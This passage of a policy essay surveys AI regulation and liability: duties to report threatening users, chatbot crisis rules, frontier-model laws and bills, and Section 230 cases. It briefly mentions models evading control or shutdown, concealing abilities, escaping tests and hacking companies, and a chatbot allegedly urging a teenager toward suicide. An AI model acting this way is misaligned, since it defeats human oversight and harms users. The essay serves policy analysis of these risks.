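The Florida case is about what the chatbot told a user, but a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raised the question of what the company should tell others. An attacker killed eight people there in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", and safety staff had recommended notifying the Canadian authorities, according to the newsletter AI Governance Lead (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting, because it had decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat.

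Families have sued OpenAI in California, and AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026) reported in July that British Columbia was preparing a suit too. In September the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

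Privacy law in Canada and the United States generally lets a company disclose information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. American law does require online providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. The nearest precedent for threats is a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. However, therapists have training and know their patients, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users it has never met.

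The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) in June. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. The maximum penalty for a company would be C$20 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but a company that had exercised due diligence would have a defence. Most companies would surely treat the guidance as binding, since following it would be the easiest way to prove diligence.

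The privacy objection is that unclear duties and large penalties will lead companies to monitor conversations and pass too many to the police. An Epoch Times opinion piece on the bill, republished by a civil liberties group, makes this case. Arithmetic supports it. If 10 of a service's 10 million users are planning an attack, a filter that catches all 10 and wrongly flags only one in every thousand other users will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Human reviewers could clear most of them, but would have to read their private conversations to do so.

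A duty to report may also discourage people from talking. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states before and after they adopted rules on therapists' duty to warn, and found that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. This is a single study, and it concerns therapists rather than chatbot providers, but it gives a reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

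A narrow duty, limited to specific and imminent threats, would avoid most of these problems, but it is close to the test that OpenAI applied in June 2025. A duty that would have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker has to cover people who talk about violence months before they act, and most people who talk that way never act. OpenAI told the government after the shooting that it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, according to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*.

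### China's broader duty

China already requires providers to report users who break the law, as part of a much wider responsibility. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a "producer" of online content. A Chinese provider is therefore responsible for the output much as a publisher is responsible for an article, whereas a company in the United States might argue that the user's request produced it.

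When a provider finds unlawful content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, fix the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service illegally, the provider must warn them or restrict or end their access, keep records and report the activity. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the Measures, this is a filing, but it works much like a licence because officials review the service before the public can use it.

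A technical standard issued in 2024 shows what the review involves. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second target is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. American chatbot laws have no similar target.

China has since added rules for particular problems. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. The draft went much further than California's requirements. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. If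 a user said they intended to kill themselves, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

China's Interim Measures differ from SB 243 and the Canadian bill mainly in controlling political speech. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, in the same article that forbids obscenity and violence. A provider therefore has to filter criticism of the government as well as advice on suicide, and its duty to report unlawful use can expose a dissident to the police. SB 243 covers only a few kinds of harm and leaves political speech alone. The Canadian bill is broader, with seven categories of harmful content according to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, but has no comparable duty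 to support the state's values. China's example shows that the same monitoring can serve crisis response or censorship, which is a good reason to write narrow duties, though it doesn't show that a crisis protocol leads to censorship.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain applies the Online Safety Act 2023 to chatbots, though the law was written mainly for social media and search engines. It requires those services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that encourages suicide or serious self-harm, and to protect children from some lawful material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

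Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other or create chatbots for others to use, or if it searches several websites or databases. A service that generates pornography must check users' ages. But a chatbot that talks privately to one person without searching the web, as in case B, may fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the duties on illegal content. That would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, but not necessarily one that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it, because dependence is not illegal content.

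### Do the safeguards work?

There is fairly good evidence that companies can change what chatbots say. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compared models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined the right answers, but clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o also found 52% fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people, so even a small failure rate affects many of them.

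Independent testing has found less consistency. In *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues (2025) reported asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians rated very high risk. On questions rated one level lower, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time and Gemini 20%. The researchers asked each question in isolation, so the study cannot show how the chatbots respond after months of conversation.

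Chatbots could give better answers without fewer people being harmed, and no published study appears to have measured whether SB 243, or any similar law, has reduced suicide, self-harm or violence. Nobody seems to have tested the three-hour reminder either, though there is little reason to expect much from telling users something they probably already know. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether they became safer or moved to other chatbots.

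The closest evidence on time limits comes from video games. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed about 7 billion hours of play from before and after China's 2019 limits on playtime for minors. They found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell, although their data did not separate children from adults. California's default limits may work better if parents use the controls, but a child can still open a second account or switch to another company's chatbot.

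From July 2027, California will collect reports of how many times chatbot providers referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in danger or because providers have become better at noticing them, and it won't show whether the referrals helped. To learn that, researchers would need to know what happened to the users afterwards. A provider could run a trial that randomly varies how its chatbot responds to signs of distress, using only responses that clinicians consider acceptable, and follow up with the users who agree to take part. None of the American laws requires such a trial.

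## The view that government should oversee the most powerful models before harm occurs

Many legislators and safety groups want the government to oversee frontier models while companies are still building and testing them, to prevent harm on the scale of an engineered epidemic. Nobody can learn to prevent such harm by studying repeated mistakes, as a chatbot provider can when improving its crisis protocol. The provider has millions of conversations to learn from, and most of its mistakes affect one person.

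### Why the duties would start before release

Damages cannot undo a catastrophe, and a company whose model helped to kill thousands of people could probably not pay what it owed. This is a reason for government to act before harm occurs. The case for imposing duties even before release is that much of the danger exists as soon as a capable model does. A thief can steal the parameters of a model that no customer has used, and a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, including for AI research. In its proposals for federal rules, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reproduces with comments, OpenAI describes early signs of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. It warns that existing institutions are not equipped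 for the problems this will create.

Overseeing models before harm occurs is difficult because legislators do not know which precautions work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may lock in the wrong precautions and late ones may leave people unprotected. The report favours making companies disclose how they manage risk and giving officials the means to check. Three people who worked on it have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

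Licensing is a more demanding approach, and it once had support within the industry. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. The federal government later saw regulation as a threat to AI development and opposed states' attempts to regulate.

### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have gone further than any American law now in force. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as well as expensive modifications of those models.

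The bill would have required a developer to protect a model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety plan before training began. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have barred the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, required outside auditors to check compliance every year, and given the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident. It would also have created a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

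The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, acting with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

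The bill's liability provisions were narrower than the debate suggested. Only public authorities could sue under it, so victims would still have had to rely on ordinary tort law. The attorney general could seek damages and a penalty if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability to a customer. A developer that took reasonable care would have owed nothing under the bill when a criminal misused its model, so Andrew Ng overstated the bill's effect when he opposed it with his comparison to electric motors.

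Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the committee's analysis, he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security.

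The point about small models is a good one, but the point about settings is less convincing for this type of risk. Using a model for diagnosis is high-risk because it happens in a hospital, while a model that can explain how to spread a pathogen is dangerous wherever people can access it.

### What California, New York and the European Union enacted

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as milder than SB 1047. Glassman's *California's SB 53* explains that the act keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but puts most of the duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

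Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, which results would make it act, how it protects the model's parameters and how it would respond to an emergency. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, the requirement that applies earliest in a model's development. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it neither bans the release of dangerous models nor requires outside audits.

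Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke into another company's database but hurt nobody, that would often not count. From 2027 the state will publish annual summaries of the incidents, but McGuireWoods (2025) notes that they will be anonymous and aggregated, so customers will not learn which companies were involved.

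New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with duties modelled on SB 53, removed the ban on release and cut the penalties by 90%. New York kept a shorter deadline than SB 53's for reporting incidents and added an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make further rules. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

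The European Union's AI Act reaches more widely than California's law because it sets a lower computing threshold and no minimum revenue. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. Developers must test their models, including by simulating attacks on them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026, and it can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model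 from the market.

The Act states these duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, fills in the detail in its chapter on safety and security. A developer that signs it agrees to go through the following steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Measure them, normally with help from independent evaluators.
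3. Compare the results with criteria that the developer set in advance, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
4. Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.
5. Keep watching the model after release and report serious incidents.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

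| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Harm in view | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 | "Systemic risk", with no number |
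| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Similar, plus filings with a new state office | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it; report to the AI Office before release under the Code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after concluding that an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
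| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who can penalise | Attorney general, since January 2026 | Attorney general, from January 2027 | European Commission, since August 2026 |

California's SB 53 and the European rules differ more in their penalties than in their duties. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so that penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A European fine could reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California is relying more on publicity, employees and the risk of later lawsuits than on penalties.

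There is little enforcement by which to judge these rules. New York cannot yet penalise anyone, and no fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models appears to have been made public. Ziosi and colleagues treat California as still at the start, with basic matters to settle, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

### How these laws treat misuse

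Deliberate misuse is a central concern of these laws, although supporters often present them as protection against AI that escapes human control. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both the number of victims and what the model does. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a violent or dishonest crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A developer that plans for a model helping with such weapons is planning for the worst version of case C.

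Case C also includes cyberattacks, and SB 53 has a gap there. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is overseeing the model, so the attack would seem to fall outside the definition however many people died, unless the model also escaped someone's control. The EU's Code doesn't have this gap, because it requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of these four types, attacks on computer systems, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

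SB 53 also excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so developers don't have to block what anyone could find in a library. But a would-be poisoner may benefit most from having a model gather scattered facts and explain why the last attempt failed. Each fact could be public even if no public source offers similar help. The phrase "substantially similar form" leaves room to treat such help as outside the exclusion, but a company's framework will have to explain how it distinguishes that help from public information.

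None of these laws makes the developer responsible for the criminal's act. If someone used a model to make a weapon, the developer would have violated SB 53 only if it had failed in its own duties, for instance by ignoring its published framework. The developer would pay any penalty to the state, and the victims would have to sue under other law.

Cases A and B mostly fall below the thresholds. One fake nude picture or one suicide is far short of 50 deaths. Even millions of separate injuries would not meet SB 53's definition, because they do not arise from a single incident. The EU's approach is less rigid. Under the Code, a signatory that finds its model's involvement led to a death has ten days to send a first report, so a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could be reportable in the EU but not in California.

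A threshold for catastrophe has to suit the consequences of crossing it. SB 53's threshold decides which risks a company must plan for, so a high figure keeps the plan to a manageable length. An emergency power might reasonably have a lower threshold. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Representative Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let the homeland security secretary slow or shut down a model after conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. The secretary could also act before anyone had died if a model concealed its abilities or evaded an order to shut down. Both figures are arbitrary, but it makes sense to require less evidence for stopping a model for a few days than for banning it.

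### Review before release in Washington

Congress has passed no law that requires a federal review of frontier models, but the Trump administration has moved towards one. In early June 2026 the president signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The account of the kill switch bill reports that the White House later abruptly restricted the release of some new models, which worried foreign governments that depend on American AI. By December, Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as the administration's current approach. They also report that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that had ordered companies to disclose incidents, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside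 safety auditors.

An informal system can start quickly, which matters when the models change every few months. It also gives officials wide discretion. A company cannot point to a legal test it has met, and a new president can abandon the reviews without anyone's approval. A statute would restrain the government as well as the developers, and three competing bills have been proposed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

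*The FRONTIER Act.* Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed in 2025 to make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act came from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who first released a much broader draft in June 2026. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought that draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

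They introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. The Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

| Developer | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Publish a safety framework; pass an annual audit; register |
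| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

These outside bodies, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. This test is sensible but very hard to apply, since nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk of a model that does not yet have users. If an organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary.

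The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million a day. The July version barred federal officials from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophe in any other way, so it would also have ended some of the White House's informal interventions.

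The bill is closely related to SB 53 but corrects two of its weaknesses. It defines catastrophic risk to include help with a "cyber weapon", and it counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, still called it "a visibility bill at heart" because most of its duties concern what companies must reveal. Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, it remains the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

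Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies, so that the less willing companies would have to accept them too. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking.

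FRONTIER lets a company release its model unless the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas a licensing rule blocks release until someone approves the model. The two therefore differ when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. Licensing is safer if the danger is real and hard to detect, but more wasteful if most models are harmless.

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon after. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

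The draft is also the first bill to address the speed of development directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast companies' models gain abilities or the resources used to build them. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on the growth of a model's abilities would be hard to apply well, because there is no agreed unit for measuring that growth. A limit on computing power would be easier to check.

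Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment, and developers would release several generations of models in that time. The Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once. The sponsors call the outline a floor that states can build on in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Representative Jacobs's office. The sponsors of all three bills will probably have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

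### Do such rules protect large companies from competition?

A large company can hire a compliance department to handle safety rules, while a small one may have to take engineers off their work. Critics therefore suspect that the rules help established developers keep out rivals, especially when those developers have asked for the rules.

The main reply to this objection is that the thresholds exempt small companies. A two-person firm that builds an app on someone else's model, for example, has no duties under SB 53. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, the sponsors argue that tying duties to heavy spending on AI research leaves smaller innovators free to build. This answers the objection for reporting duties, since a company that can spend a billion dollars on AI can also afford to write a safety framework. It is less persuasive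 for licensing, because a six-month wait would hurt a young company with one model and limited investor funding more than it would hurt Google.

Exempting companies with little revenue can also exempt very capable models. A laboratory could spend billions of its investors' dollars on such a model while selling nothing. The laboratory would not be a large developer under SB 53 or the July version of FRONTIER, so it would not have to publish a framework or, under FRONTIER, pass an audit. Revenue indicates which companies can afford the paperwork, but a company with little revenue may build an equally dangerous model. The EU avoids this problem by basing its duties on the model rather than the company's income.

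The leading companies do not always ask for strict rules, either. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, the industry's influence may do more to weaken the rules than to harm smaller rivals.

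### Can companies write their own rules?

SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks but lets them decide most of the commitments they make in them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups told Senate leaders in September that the government must set the safety standards and require independent audits. In the announcement of the SAFE AI outline, Representative Jacobs made the same complaint, saying that "no industry gets to police itself", and pointed to models that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies.

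Penalizing companies for breaking their promises also gives their lawyers a reason to make those promises vague. A dispute from February 2026 illustrates this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyberattack ability. OpenAI denied the allegation and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the rule it had written as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also act by itself for long periods.

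Defenders of SB 53 reply that the allegation was possible only because the company had to publish its framework and follow it. Before 2026, a developer that broke a safety promise risked only embarrassment. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies have much of the technical expertise, and that a regulator who set detailed standards now would probably lock in some bad ones. They present SB 53 as a first step that will produce the evidence for better rules.

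That argument supports starting with SB 53 more than it supports stopping there. California's "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification, because SB 53 requires no audit, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves want the state to strengthen its system of evaluation. Minimum requirements for the frameworks would prevent the vaguest promises, and the July FRONTIER Act would have had a federal official write such requirements within 180 days. Outside auditors would help too, but under that bill the developer would choose and pay the organisation that judged it, much as companies pay the accountants who audit their books. Evidently to guard against this conflict of interest, the bill would also have had Congress's own auditors report every year on whether these organisations were independent. The SAFE AI draft avoids the conflict by using government evaluators, provided that the government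 can recruit enough people who understand the models.

### Is counting operations too crude?

The number of operations depends on the size of the model and how much it reads during training. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts the computation used to train a model and doesn't measure whether the model can help anyone build a weapon. A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads, needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁶.

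The measure also becomes less accurate with time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in a little over two years. A developer could then use only 10²⁵ operations to match a model that had needed 10²⁶, and stay outside SB 53. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities with much less computation.

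Legislators could define frontier models by what they can do. A bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. This definition describes the danger much better than a count of training operations does, but a developer can apply it with confidence only after building and testing the model. Duties that begin during development need a test that works at that point. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the chips and electricity that the company used.

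The best reply to the objection is therefore that regulators count operations only to choose which models to examine more closely, which works tolerably well if officials can correct the mistakes. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate a capable model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The July FRONTIER Act let its new regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, which protects companies from a growing burden but prevents the regulator from extending oversight to cheaper models with dangerous abilities.

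## Whether courts can already hold AI companies responsible for outputs

New liability statutes add little if courts can already make AI companies pay for harm caused by what their models produce. Bessent and Sacks assume they can, while the sponsors of the AI LEAD Act evidently doubt it. There is little evidence so far, since no American court appears to have ordered a developer to pay damages for something a chatbot wrote, though several judges have refused to dismiss such claims.

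Most of the rulings are on *motions to dismiss*, which are requests by a company to end a lawsuit before the two sides gather evidence. The judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. A claimant who survives the motion has not yet proved anything, but can usually demand the company's internal documents and is in a much better position to negotiate a settlement.

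### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 shields an online service from liability for content that others supply, but not for content it helped to create or develop, even "in part". If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook's owner, Meta. The neighbour can sue Meta if one of its employees wrote the libel.

Almost every website shapes its users' posts a little, so courts had to decide how much shaping makes a site lose its protection from liability. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked whether the service had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The flat-sharing site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. It lost its protection for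 those questions but kept it for a box where users could write what they liked.

Many lawyers think Section 230 does not protect a chatbot's answers, because the developer's model writes them and the user supplies only the question. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. The law firm Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) compares a protected service to the owner of a pipe, who is not responsible for the quality of other people's water. That comparison does not cover a company that adds its own water.

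The contrary argument is that a model only processes what others put into it. Its training text came from other people, the prompt comes from the user, and the model runs the same calculation whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Courts have protected automated processing before. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), an appeals court held that Section 230 covered algorithms that suggested Hamas material to users. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that X did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts. Those systems promoted or removed things that people had written. A chatbot that reproduces a web page word for word does something similar, and summarising the page is close to that. The argument is weakest when the model invents a claim, because no other person supplied it.

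Appeals courts disagree even about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old had died after TikTok showed her a video of a dangerous dare. The Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's selection of videos because it was the company's own expression. If choosing other people's videos is a company's own expression, composing new sentences surely is too. But Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, lists nine earlier appeals court rulings that interpreted Section 230's protection more broadly.

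The closest rulings on generative AI concern Meta's advertising tools. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam ads on Facebook that used his likeness, alleging that Meta's tools had helped shape them. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because the extent of Meta's contribution to the ads was a question of fact.

*Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, went further. Victims of an investment scam alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative tools to produce the text and images in their advertisements. Judge Richard Seeborg considered these allegations stronger than Forrest's. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, describe his example, in which scammers ask for an advertisement promising astronomical returns and the tool adds a line about people tired of living pay cheque to pay cheque. The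 judge wrote that the scammers did not come up with that line and that "it was all Meta". No court has yet found that the events the victims allege took place.

Whether Meta created an advertisement or contributed to it could decide the case. Baran and colleagues explain that a company that only helps someone else break the law is usually liable only if it knew what that person was doing. A creator can be liable directly, and for some claims, such as false advertising under federal law, the claimant need not prove intent. They call the judge's reasoning unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit and say it binds no other court. They also cite *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, as support for the older rule that a platform keeps its protection if its tool merely helps an advertisement attract attention.

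Distinguishing what a user requests from what the tool adds would affect the four cases differently. In case B the teenager did not ask the chatbot for encouragement, so the harmful words are plainly the model's. In case A the man asked for a nude picture of his colleague and got one. The company could argue that he supplied what makes the picture unlawful, although the model drew every part of it.

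Families may also be able to avoid the Section 230 question by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. The claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. OpenAI has nonetheless listed Section 230 among its defences in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine.

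### Free speech, and whether a chatbot is a product

A company that calls a chatbot's output its own expression weakens its claim to Section 230 immunity but gains an argument under the First Amendment. American courts seldom hold anyone liable for publishing ideas or advice. They have also been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not apply to the information in the book. The EU's Court of Justice drew much the same distinction in *Krone*.

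*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first important test of both defences for a chatbot. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son Sewell Setzer had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. According to Henson, Garcia alleged in her complaint that the chatbot urged him to "come home" seconds before he killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The company had not relied on Section 230 in its motion.

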